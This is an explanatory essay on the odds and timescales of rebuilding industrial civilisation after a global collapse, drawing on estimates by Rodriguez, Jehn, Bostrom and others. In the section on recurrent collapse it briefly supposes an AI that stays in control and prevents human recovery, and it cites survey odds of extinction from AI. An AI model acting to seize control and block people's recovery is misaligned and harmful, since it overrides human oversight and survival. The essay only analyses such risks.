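Without coal, people could make charcoal by heating wood with little air. Charcoal burns hotter than coal and contains fewer pollutants, and Brazil still uses it to make a large share of its steel. Wood would be plentiful at first, because forests would grow back over abandoned fields within a decade or two, but it would become scarcer as the population recovered. By Elizabethan times, the English had cut down so much forest near their towns that the price of wood was rising, which is partly why they turned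 to coal.

Wind and water could provide electricity with fairly simple equipment. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. Rodriguez estimates that an average European's way of life uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, and an American's 90,000. One such windmill could therefore supply enough energy for one European, or about half of what an American uses. A village could run lights, radios and a workshop on a few of them, but a city of a million people living as Europeans do now would need about 800,000 windmills.

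Solar panels would come much later, because their silicon has to be nearly as pure as the silicon in computer chips, and purifying it takes a lot of energy that a society would already need to have. Mirrors are much easier to make, and could focus sunlight to boil water for a steam engine. Getting enough heat in one place to smelt metal or make cement would be harder, and industry needs a great deal of both materials.

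In a 2015 essay, Dartnell asked whether people could build an industrial civilisation without fossil fuels. He answered "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", as quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. The best approach he found was to burn wood for heat and use renewable sources for electricity, which would work only for a fairly small population.

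The supply of metal is much less worrying. Mining moves metal from the ground into buildings and machines, where most of it remains. Dartnell says survivors could smelt the remains of a skyscraper 1,000 years later, since even badly corroded steel is a rich ore. They could also salvage parts that were very hard to make the first time. The first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but they could use one good screw from an old workshop to cut many more.

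Some other materials would be harder to replace. Miners have taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits, so people would have to make sulphuric acid from pyrite, a common mineral. Rubber trees grow only in the tropics, so people elsewhere would need long-distance trade to make new tyres. These shortages would slow recovery, but people could work around each of them.

A reader of Rodriguez's draft described how expensive energy could stop people from getting richer, rather than just slow them down. In most farming societies before industry, population grew about as fast as output, so most people stayed poor. If a wood-burning economy and its population both grew by 0.3% a year, the economy would be about 4.5 times as large after 500 years, but people would be no richer on average. If output grew by 0.5% a year and population still grew by 0.3%, people would be nearly three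 times as rich. Cheap coal may have helped Britain's output start to outgrow its population in this way.

This is the best reason to think that a shortage of fuel could have permanent effects. But the effects would be permanent only if every society stayed on the first path for ever, including those with coal nearby, good rivers for water power, or birth rates low enough for people to get richer even if output grew slowly.

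### A climate that is worse for farming

Rodriguez says climate change is probably the main reason she now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft. Extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to present levels. Nuclear winter would end within decades, so warming from pre-war emissions might matter more to distant generations.

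MacAskill is less worried about warming. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he accepts that it would damage farming in the tropics, but expects temperate regions to suffer less and frozen land further north to become usable. He was arguing that warming would not directly cause a collapse, partly because rich countries could adapt. There would be no rich countries after a collapse, but his point about geography would still hold, because survivors could move towards land that suited their crops.

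For farming, a stable climate may matter more than the average temperature. If people first took up farming because the climate had become stable, repeated swings between drought and flood could make farming fail even where the average temperature was comfortable. Thawed soil in the far north may also be poor. However, the survivors' descendants would start with crops bred over thousands of years, while the first farmers had to start with wild plants.

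Climate could permanently prevent recovery only if no region could feed more than scattered villages. Industry needs surplus food so that some people can make tools and machines while others farm. Rodriguez thinks one farm worker with good crop rotation, fertiliser and simple machinery could feed five other people. If a harsher climate cut that to one other person, half of all adults could still do other work, which is more than many pre-industrial societies managed. The danger is therefore greatest if the climate became so hot or unstable that farmers could barely feed themselves.

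A crop disease could have a similar effect, and it could spread to places with good weather. A reader of the draft observed that without the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize, the only early farming civilisation still possible would have been the one in the Andes. The reader also suggested that a lasting human disease might keep people from living close together in towns. Mirror bacteria might cause both kinds of disease if they behaved as their critics fear.

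### Knowledge after the experts have died

People who remembered industrial life could teach others for perhaps sixty years. After that, everyone would depend on books, ruins and what their parents had told them. Rodriguez thinks recovery would become much harder at that point.

Societies have sometimes lost useful skills even with examples in front of them. People on one of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck on their island for generations. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build with concrete and did not regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still standing in Rome.

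Henrich explains why small groups are especially likely to lose skills. Most pupils end up slightly worse than the best teacher, so a craft declines unless some match or improve on the teacher's work. Suppose each pupil has a 1% chance of doing so. With ten pupils, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 1,000 pupils, it is almost certain. A village might therefore forget how to make good steel within a few generations, while a region with many smiths in contact would keep the skill.

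Rodriguez's main reply is that neither the islanders nor medieval builders had libraries like ours. The world has about 2.6 million, of which some 700,000 are in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. About 80,000 are in countries that are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. The number of safe libraries is probably lower, because many of the 80,000 must be in the wetter parts of those countries. But a few hundred good collections on different continents could preserve most of the important science, as long as people could still read them.

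Ordinary libraries are not designed for rebuilding industry. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that a modern book may explain how a factory makes something today, but someone with no tools needs to know what to make first, and what that will allow them to make next. He has proposed storing guides that set out these steps in order. He attempted such a guide in his own book, *The Knowledge*, but it has only 300 pages and mentions mathematics in a single footnote.

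Attempts to make technology from raw or salvaged materials have had mixed results. Dartnell made glass from sand, seashells and soda ash in a weekend. In the 1980s, a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from old car parts. But when the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, the toaster worked for only thirty seconds.

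All these people lived in an industrial world, with shops, teachers and enough to eat. Their successes show that one skilled person can restart many basic crafts, and Thwaites's toaster shows how many other industries even a cheap appliance depends on. Alexander Rose, the head of the Long Now Foundation, which collects books for rebuilding civilisation, says that an aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it. Engineers also learn much of their skill by working beside other engineers, and can't write all of it down.

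Lost knowledge is a good reason to expect a slow recovery, but a less convincing reason to expect a permanent loss, because people once discovered all of it without books. If every library burned, the survivors' descendants would be in roughly the position of their distant ancestors, but with scrap metal to reuse and crops already domesticated.

Even if survivors remembered how to rebuild, they might choose not to, because technology had just killed billions of people. Rodriguez finds it implausible that this would prevent rebuilding forever. Every group would have to keep to the decision, even though any group that broke it would gain better harvests and weapons. Governments have banned particular technologies, such as genetically modified crops in 26 countries, but she could not think of one that everyone had given up without some substitute. Enforcing a worldwide ban would itself require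 advanced weapons and surveillance.

### How long recovery might take

To estimate recovery times, Rodriguez started with her average waits for a first industrial revolution and asked how much faster people would industrialise the second time. She gave each advantage or disadvantage a multiplier, where 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover tools and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 |
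| Knowledge from books and ruins | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values, including the scientific method | 5 to 10 |
| Dislike of technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 |

She divides 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 to get her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 years the same way gives her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years. She expects farming to return within years if the climate is stable, so the wait for it adds almost nothing to the total.

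The largest multiplier is also the one she calls very speculative. She justifies it by asking how much faster people would have got through the Middle Ages if they had understood and used the scientific method. If surviving institutions and values made no difference, the combined multiplier would be between 0.54 and 9. Her best guess for the recovery time would then be about 1,100 to 18,000 years, and her pessimistic range about 10,000 to 165,000. With a multiplier of 0.54, recovery would be slower than the original industrial revolution.

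These ranges are also only for the average wait, and under her model the actual wait could, by chance, be much longer. If the average were 3,700 years, there would still be a 5% chance of waiting more than 11,000 years.

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, used a different method in *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024). Jehn divided the path from hunting and gathering to modern industry into three steps and looked for evidence of how long each took in the past.

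| Step | Typical time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | The development of farming in the Near East, and prehistoric population recoveries |
| Early farming to a pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | The growth of complex societies in 23 regions |
| Pre-industrial state to modern industry | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

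The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The evidence is best for the middle step, where Wand and Hoyer found a similar pattern of growth in many parts of the world. For the first step, Jehn relies partly on how long prehistoric populations took to recover from declines. They usually took 100 to 500 years, and at most 2,000. These recoveries are only indirect evidence, because a population can shrink and grow again without inventing farming.

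Jehn's figures are for how long each step takes if it succeeds, and they assume good conditions. He thinks the middle step, from farming to pre-industrial civilisation, is likely to succeed because it has happened independently in China, Europe and the Americas. He is less sure about the first step, to farming, because people lived without it for most of the past 200,000 years, and about the last, to industry, because it has happened only once. He therefore expects people to return to pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years, but considers anything beyond that quite uncertain.

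The two estimates differ most in their assumptions about how much survivors would remember. Jehn's estimate starts with the time people took to invent farming, while Rodriguez assumes survivors would have books and could look for stored seeds. If some people never stopped farming, which seems likely given how many subsistence farmers there are today, Jehn's total falls to about 3,000 years. If a pre-industrial state survived somewhere, it falls to 500 years.

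Ladish is much more optimistic and expects full recovery within a few decades to a couple of hundred years, with governments doing much of the work because individuals lack the resources. That is plausible if some governments survive or quickly re-form, but less so if only scattered bands remain. Some readers of Rodriguez's draft thought she was too pessimistic even about that case. One suggested that people could return to something like ancient Athens within a century, and then need only another century to copy the machines they found in books and ruins.

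Such fast recoveries resemble the growth of countries that industrialised late. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using methods that other countries had already developed. But China could also buy machines from those countries, sell goods to them and send students to their universities. After a worldwide collapse, people would have to rely on old instructions and broken machines, so Jehn thinks 500 years is a better estimate for this step.

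The estimates also define recovery differently. Jehn means a return to a society like today's richest countries. Rodriguez defines it less exactly, and one reader took her to mean a world with roughly the technology of 1945. People might restore electricity and steel in 200 years and still need centuries more to make advanced computer chips, which depend on suppliers in many countries.

### What earlier collapses can show

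Societies have collapsed many times, and people have usually built new ones. The Hittite and Mycenaean civilisations of the eastern Mediterranean fell between about 1200 and 1150 BCE, but Greek cities were flourishing again several centuries later. The city of Rome took much longer to recover, and its population did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after the western empire fell.

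Rome did not regain its ancient population until the 1930s, but one city is a poor guide to how long civilisation took to recover. Other cities had outgrown ancient Rome long before then, and people elsewhere preserved or improved much of what the Romans had known. Hiroshima, by contrast, could make recovery look quicker than it would be. Its population returned to its previous level within about ten years of the atomic bombing, but the rest of Japan and then a growing world economy helped to rebuild it.

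As Bostrom notes, every known collapse has been local, and no society has lost industry and later regained it without outside help. History is therefore good evidence that people can repeatedly rebuild farming, cities and states, but it provides almost no direct evidence about whether they could then rebuild industry.

Riris and colleagues combined 16 archaeological studies covering 30,000 years and found that prehistoric populations that declined more often tended to recover faster. Jehn, who uses their data, points out that modern civilisation has had little practice at recovering, so it might recover more slowly.

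Haydn Belfield, in his chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, considers a collapse without recovery unlikely but does not rule it out. Bostrom and MacAskill also expect people to rebuild. Jebari and Jehn are more doubtful, mainly because industry has arisen only once. None of the four obstacles looks permanent by itself, but they could reinforce one another. A harsh climate would keep the population small, a small population would lose more skills, and people with fewer skills would find it harder to mine deep coal or breed better crops. The most credible case for permanent stagnation is that these combined effects would keep survivors from rebuilding, even though they could overcome any one obstacle alone.

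### Whether good values and institutions would return

Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the rebuilt world. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* separates this from technology by splitting the chance of a full recovery into two parts:

P(full recovery) = P(technology recovers) × P(values recover, given that technology has)

If technology had a 90% chance of returning and good values then had a 60% chance, the chance of recovering both would be 54%. Most of the risk would be that good values didn't return. But people would first have to agree on which values were good. The essay's examples are democracy, individualism, equality and secularism, and many people would dispute at least one of them.

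Beckstead argued at Open Philanthropy that both the scientific and the social progress of the last few centuries have no historical parallel. He feared that a catastrophe could halt or reverse the social progress, especially if the worst damage fell on the places that had led it. Open societies might then lose power relative to authoritarian ones.

MacAskill adds that a nuclear war could destroy many of today's democracies directly. He also thinks the world is more democratic now than we should expect if history were rerun, so a rebuilt civilisation would probably be less democratic. He expects survivors of a catastrophe to be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas.

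There are good replies to the first of these arguments. A war between the largest nuclear powers would hit many democracies, but Australia, New Zealand and Iceland are democracies too, and they are among the places most likely to feed themselves through a nuclear winter. If they kept their institutions, democracy would not need to be reinvented. *Democratic Resilience* also reports that societies in which more people took part in decisions tended to recover better from past disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. Such societies might therefore grow faster than their rivals after a collapse.

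The argument from re-running history is harder to assess. By one rough count of 74 major civilisations, democracy arose independently about four times, in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala, in present-day Mexico. The count is weak evidence, because an AI model compiled the list and a person only quickly checked the borderline cases. Taken at face value, it implies that each civilisation has about a 5% chance of inventing democracy. With 30 separate societies after a collapse, the chance that at least one would invent it is about 81%, but on average fewer than two would.

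Democracy would probably exist somewhere, but it might not be common. Whether it spread would depend on what made it spread before. If industry tends to produce democracy, for example by creating an educated population that rulers cannot easily ignore, democracy might return when industry does. If it spread mainly because particular countries won particular wars, the rebuilt world could easily be less free than ours. MacAskill's claim is only about the average outcome, and it seems right in that form, because the present is unusually democratic and a new start has more room to fall short of it than to improve on it.

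A catastrophe could either weaken or strengthen trust. People who had starved while their neighbours hoarded food might teach their children to fear strangers, and a reader of Rodriguez's draft worried that less trusting people might be more likely to survive. But groups that could not cooperate would find it harder to irrigate fields, defend themselves or run a mine. Over several centuries, the groups that rebuilt industry would probably be those that had learned to cooperate, although a harsh government can also force people to work together.

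If recovery took 3,000 years, the first survivors' attitudes would have time to change. Those attitudes would matter more after a quick recovery, because a frightened and divided generation might regain powerful technology before its members trusted one another again. The same reader feared that people could then build their values into advanced AI, which might preserve those values long after the fears behind them had faded.

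## Whether recovery would come in time

Recovery "in time" here means recovery before humanity dies out. Whether that happens depends on how long recovery takes and on the hazard rate, the chance of extinction in each year. If rebuilding industry took 3,700 years, for example, people would have to survive that long without it. The Earth should stay habitable for far longer than any plausible recovery would take.

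### The chance of surviving until recovery

If recovery takes T years and the hazard rate h is the same in all of them, the chance of lasting until recovery is

P(in time) = e^(−hT)

Only the product of h and T matters, so doubling the wait has the same effect as doubling the yearly danger. The times in the table come from Rodriguez. The first two are the ends of her best-guess range, 33,000 years is the top of her pessimistic range, and 250,000 years is roughly how long our species took to industrialise the first time. The lowest hazard rate is one she uses for natural dangers, and the other two are illustrations.

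| Time to recover | Hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 69% | 2% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 4% | Practically zero |
| 250,000 years | 75% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

A recovery that took a century would probably succeed at any of these rates. Whether one that took 33,000 years would succeed depends almost entirely on the hazard.

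Rodriguez gives slow recoveries a better chance than this formula does. At a hazard of 1 in 14,000, her figure for a 33,000-year recovery is 32%, while the formula gives about 9%. Her percentages closely match a formula in which the wait is random, as in her model of the first industrial revolution, and T is only its average. Industry then has a chance of 1/T of returning each year, and the chance that it returns before people die out is

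(1/T) ÷ (1/T + h) = 1/(1 + hT)

This is higher because some societies happen to recover early. The gap is very large when the hazard rate is high. For a recovery averaging 300,000 years and an annual hazard of 1 in 14,000, she gives a 4.5% chance, while a fixed wait of that length would give about one in two billion. At the lowest hazard rate, the two models give nearly the same result. The random model makes sense if recovery needs several conditions to coincide by chance. A fixed wait better suits slow, unavoidable processes, such as the regrowth of a population.

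### Where the natural hazard rate comes from

The figure of 1 in 870,000 comes from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. There are no past human extinctions to count, so they examined which yearly risks of extinction would be consistent with how long people have already survived. The genus *Homo*, which includes our species and its closest extinct relatives, is about two million years old. At a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, and at any higher risk the chance would have been lower.

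The number is therefore an upper limit, and the true natural rate could be much lower. It also depends on which survival record we use. If we count only the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has certainly existed, the same method gives 1 in 87,000 a year, and a 33,000-year recovery then has a 68% chance of coming in time. Rodriguez's other rate, 1 in 14,000 a year, is extremely cautious, because if the natural hazard were that high, our species would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving until now.

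One objection is that only survivors can study their own record, so natural dangers might look smaller than they are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if people typically died out within 1,000 years, the few lineages that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and would look back on only about 1,000 years of survival. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

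The correction could be much larger if science always took about 200,000 years to develop, because every scientific species would have a long record of survival, however dangerous its world was. The three researchers find this implausible. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing was evidently not fixed.

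### Whether survivors would face more than the natural rate

Being few and poor would not alone make survivors too different from our ancestors for the historical record to be relevant. For most of those two million years, our ancestors were also few and had no farms or medicine. They lived through disasters that would kill many people today. The most severe volcanic eruption of the period happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Some researchers argue that human numbers fell sharply around then, but this is disputed.

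The survivors of a modern catastrophe could still be worse off than their ancestors. Many would not know how to live off the land around them, as hunter-gatherers did. If people remained only on a few islands, a regional disaster could kill everyone. By one recent estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about every 17,000 years. At that rate, a 33,000-year recovery would have about an 86% chance of including at least one. Our ancestors must have lived through many such eruptions, but they were not confined to a few islands.

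Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their result to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history, so it doesn't cover leftover nuclear weapons, mirror bacteria in the soil or a hostile AI. These could easily matter more than all natural dangers combined. If mirror bacteria added a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total including natural dangers would be about 1 in 9,900, and eliminating every asteroid and volcano would barely reduce it.

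We don't know the hazard rate after a collapse, and most of the risk may come from the possibility that it is high. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1 in 870,000 per year and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. A recovery that takes 33,000 years then has an 87% chance of coming in time. The higher rate accounts for about ten percentage points of the 13% chance of failure.

The danger from having so few people should fade as the population grows. A population of 8,000 growing by 0.5% a year would exceed one million after 1,000 years. Unless something kept the population small, it would be too pessimistic to assume that the high risk of the first century would last for the next 30,000 years.

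### How long the vulnerable period would last

When the danger changes over time, each period contributes its own hazard multiplied by its length. If the hazard is h₁ for T₁ years and h₂ for the next T₂ years, the chance of surviving both periods is

e^−(h₁T₁ + h₂T₂)

One century at a risk of 1 in 1,000 is as dangerous as 87,000 years at a risk of 1 in 870,000. A short period of high risk could therefore be more dangerous than the entire slow recovery that followed.

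Optimists expect the vulnerable period after a war to last about a century, and certainly not thousands of years. Western Europe recovered from the Second World War within a few years, and American aid under the Marshall Plan was worth only about 3% of the recipients' combined national income. Economists who studied the American bombing of Vietnam found no clear lasting effect on poverty, literacy or population density by 2002. Recovery from a war 10 to 30 times as severe as the Second World War would take longer, but optimists still expect civilisation to stabilise somewhere within decades or centuries. One place this might happen is New Zealand, which has about five million people.

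Like Hiroshima, these places had outside help, so their recovery is weak evidence that the world could recover from a global collapse. Europe had more help than the size of the Marshall Plan suggests, because it could also trade with an undamaged American economy.

Pessimists reply that even a century may be too long. If people are close to developing very dangerous technologies, the state of the world over the next hundred years could determine how they handle them. Governments that had just fought a nuclear war might be less willing to share information about a new pathogen or agree on limits for AI. They might also rush to build weapons because they feared another attack.

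This reply depends on dangerous research continuing during the recovery. After a full collapse, laboratories would have no power and researchers would be looking for food, so most of that research would stop. It could continue after a smaller disaster that left research and industry intact in several countries. The century after a war that stopped short of collapse might therefore be more dangerous in this respect than the century after a war that destroyed industry everywhere.

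The two sides are also partly measuring different kinds of recovery. Food supplies might be secure within ten years and factories running again within 100, while trust between former enemies might take longer. A single date for the end of the vulnerable period would hide these differences.

### Recovering and collapsing again

Recovery would bring back the power to cause another collapse. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. A society that regained the technology of 1945 would have to get through similar crises.

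Bostrom argues that the cause of a recurrent collapse must meet three conditions:

1. It is strong enough to bring down the whole of global civilisation.
2. It is too weak to cause human extinction.
3. It can plausibly return each time people rebuild to a certain level, despite chance differences between civilisations and their attempts to learn from earlier failures.

Nuclear weapons might meet all three conditions. The physics would be the same for every civilisation, and a large war might destroy industry but leave survivors. Engineered diseases might also qualify, though a sufficiently bad one would fail the second condition. An AI that stayed in control would be less likely to cause a cycle of collapse and recovery, because it could prevent the first recovery.

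Bostrom doubts that a cycle of collapse and recovery could continue for ever, because each round is another chance either to escape through more advanced technology or to collapse for good. He uses "never-ending" to mean a very long series of such rounds that ends in extinction before humanity reaches technological maturity.

A simple model shows what the odds might be. Suppose each industrial period ends in collapse with probability p, and otherwise ends with civilisation becoming permanently safe. Each collapse has a probability q of being unrecovered, which here includes extinction. The chance E of eventually escaping, measured from the start of an industrial period, is the chance of escaping at once plus the chance of collapsing, recovering and then escaping later:

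E = (1 − p) + p(1 − q)E

Solving for E gives

E = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − q))

| Chance that an industrial period ends in collapse | 4% of collapses unrecovered | 20% unrecovered | 50% unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 83% | 67% |
| 90% | 74% | 36% | 18% |
| 99% | 20% | 5% | 2% |

The 4% matches the chance of dying out during a 33,000-year recovery at the lowest hazard rate in the earlier table. With that figure, humanity would probably escape even if nine industrial periods in ten ended in collapse, because it would get many attempts. However, the 4% covers only natural extinction, not the other ways recovery could fail, such as a climate in which nobody can grow enough food to support a town.

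The result also depends on p and q staying the same. When p is 90% and q is 4%, humanity goes through about seven industrial periods on average before it either escapes or fails for good. But each recovery would leave less coal for the next. If q rose from 4% after the first collapse to 20% after the second, 50% after the third and 100% after the fourth, the chance of escape would fall from 74% to 28%.

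People might also learn from their ancestors' mistakes. If q stayed at 4%, but p fell from 90% in the first industrial period to 70% in the second and 50% in every later one, the chance of escape would rise to 92%. But survivors who remembered that a war had destroyed the old world might still disagree about who had started it, and nobody knows whether knowledge would accumulate faster than fuel ran out.

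Keeping p and q constant can also understate the harm of a collapse. If the next industrial period had the same prospects as ours, a collapse today would destroy only 4% of humanity's chance of escaping. If the next period had only half our chance, the collapse would destroy 52%. That loss would make the collapse existential under the lower of Greaves's two suggested thresholds, if nearly all the value of the future depends on escaping.

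Bostrom raises an argument against a long series of collapses and recoveries. If histories with many industrial periods of similar population were common, most people in industrial times would live in a later period. We seem to be in the first. He suggests that extinction or a lasting transformation might therefore be more likely than we would otherwise think. The argument relies on contested rules for reasoning from one's own place in history, and some people must live in the first period however many follow.

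### A model with more stages

*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the future into more stages and lets users enter their own probabilities of moving from one to another.

| Stage | What it means |
|---|---|
| Preindustrial | Technology is below the level of the first industrial revolution |
| Industrial | Factories exist, but no weapons able to bring down civilisation |
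| Current perils | The period since 1945, to which humanity can never return |
| Future perils | People have suffered a serious setback and again have such weapons |
| Multiplanetary | At least two separate settlements could each carry on without the others |
| Interstellar | Settlements exist around different stars, or civilisation is safe in some other way |
| Extinction | Life of the kind the user values has died out |

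An earlier version of the model included a stage for the immediate struggle to survive. Arepo removed it because Rodriguez had concluded that people would almost certainly survive this stage. That simplification is reasonable for many disasters, but not for a combined attack that left only a few thousand people alive. Anyone using the model for such an attack would need to add the risk back.

Separating current from future perils is better than using one value of p for every industrial period. A later civilisation would have a past cataclysm to learn from and old technology to study, but little or no fossil fuel. It would also have to go through its nuclear age from the beginning, while we have already survived several decades of ours. Other resources might be less of a problem. For example, using phosphorus scatters its atoms but doesn't destroy them, so later societies might find ways to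 collect them.

Arepo also allows that a disaster might wreck much of modern technology but leave the nuclear arsenals and a good part of industry, or let people restore them very quickly. Humanity could then go straight from the current perils to the future ones, without the long preindustrial period in which nobody could fight a nuclear war.

Slower progress would make each dangerous period longer. Suppose an industrial society has a 0.5% chance each year of collapsing and a 0.5% chance of becoming permanently safe. Half of such societies would collapse before becoming safe. If expensive energy cut the yearly chance of becoming safe to 0.1%, five in six would. A shortage of coal could therefore do lasting harm even if it didn't prevent rebuilding, because people might live with dangerous weapons for centuries before they could settle beyond Earth.

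The stages make it easier to see where two people disagree, but they do not supply the probabilities. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, which presents calculators based on these models, warns users not to take any single result too seriously. It also argues that donors already rely on such numbers without stating them. For example, someone who funds only extinction prevention to benefit the long-term future is assuming that the same money would do less good if spent on preventing smaller catastrophes. That is a fair argument for writing the assumptions down, but entering them into a calculator does not make them more accurate.

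### A simulation of the next 1,000 years

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated cycles of collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures to estimate how much of the time a technological civilisation would be active. This was partly to estimate how easily astronomers could detect other civilisations in the galaxy.

Each civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. After a collapse, it loses part of its technology and stays inactive for a set number of years. It then gets back a fixed share of its original resources and starts again. The table gives the settings and results for five of the ten futures.

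| Future | Starting resources | Used each year | Yearly chance of disaster | Years inactive after a collapse | Resources restored | Share of 1,000 years active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 20 | 80% | 99% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 0 | 70 | 35% | 87% |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 60 | 20% | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 38% |

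The results in the last row follow directly from the settings. A stock of 600 lasts for 240 years if people use 2.5 a year. After each collapse, the civilisation is inactive for a century and gets back 60, which lasts 24 years. Six of these revivals fit into the 1,000 years, so the civilisation is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38% of the time. The Golden Age never collapses because it uses no resources and faces no disasters.

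Some of the settings are also hard to defend. "Living with the Land" is supposed to have little impact on its environment, yet it uses up resources faster than any other society. Blanco and colleagues took the rates of technological growth from an earlier set of scenarios and chose the other values to fit their descriptions of each society. They say the values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". They ran each future 200 times with small random changes, mostly of about 5%, so the spread of their results greatly understates how uncertain the settings are.

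The simulation cannot show whether recovery would come in time, because civilisation always recovers in it. The longest standard delay is a century, which is the low end of Rodriguez's best guess. No disaster in the simulation can kill everyone, which also weakens one of its main conclusions, that using fewer resources may be at least as important as preventing existential hazards. Preventing a war looks less important if the war can only cause a temporary collapse than if it might cause extinction.

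Blanco and colleagues also found that the share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the outcome in their model. This is because their equations give technology no influence on how fast people use resources, how often they collapse or how soon they recover. In a real collapse, though, surviving knowledge could speed up recovery by thousands of years.

The researchers also discuss ways to speed up recovery, though not in their equations. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store in the Norwegian Arctic, already holds more than a million seed samples. But later generations would have to find such stores and any guides like Dartnell's, and understand their contents. People who design warnings for nuclear waste sites face a similar problem, since their messages must make sense to readers who may not share their language or customs.

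## How likely unrecoverable damage is and how far the estimates can be trusted

Few published estimates give the chance that people would never recover from a collapse. Most give the chance that a disaster kills a given number of people, or everyone. The estimates also differ by large factors, partly because forecasters hold different beliefs and partly because they answer different questions.

### The main estimates

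In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, gave out an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median estimates of the chance of different disasters before 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their 1 in 50 estimate for engineered pandemics from this survey.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
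|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. Dividing the last column by the one before it shows roughly how often participants expected a disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. The result is 10% for nuclear war, 20% for an engineered pandemic and 100% for AI. It is rough because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, so the medians are too high if some people left a blank to mean zero.

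In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He gave about 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. These are one person's judgements, but they cover the outcome this report is about, because his definition of existential catastrophe includes a collapse without recovery. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post that compares his total with later forecasts, describes that total as the chance of extinction, which is a narrower outcome.

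The later forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they forecast and debated in four stages, and earned rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

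The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, a page on a partly machine-written reference site, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

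| Estimate | Outcome | Period | From AI | From all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction | Before 2100 | 5% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% | 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% | 1% |

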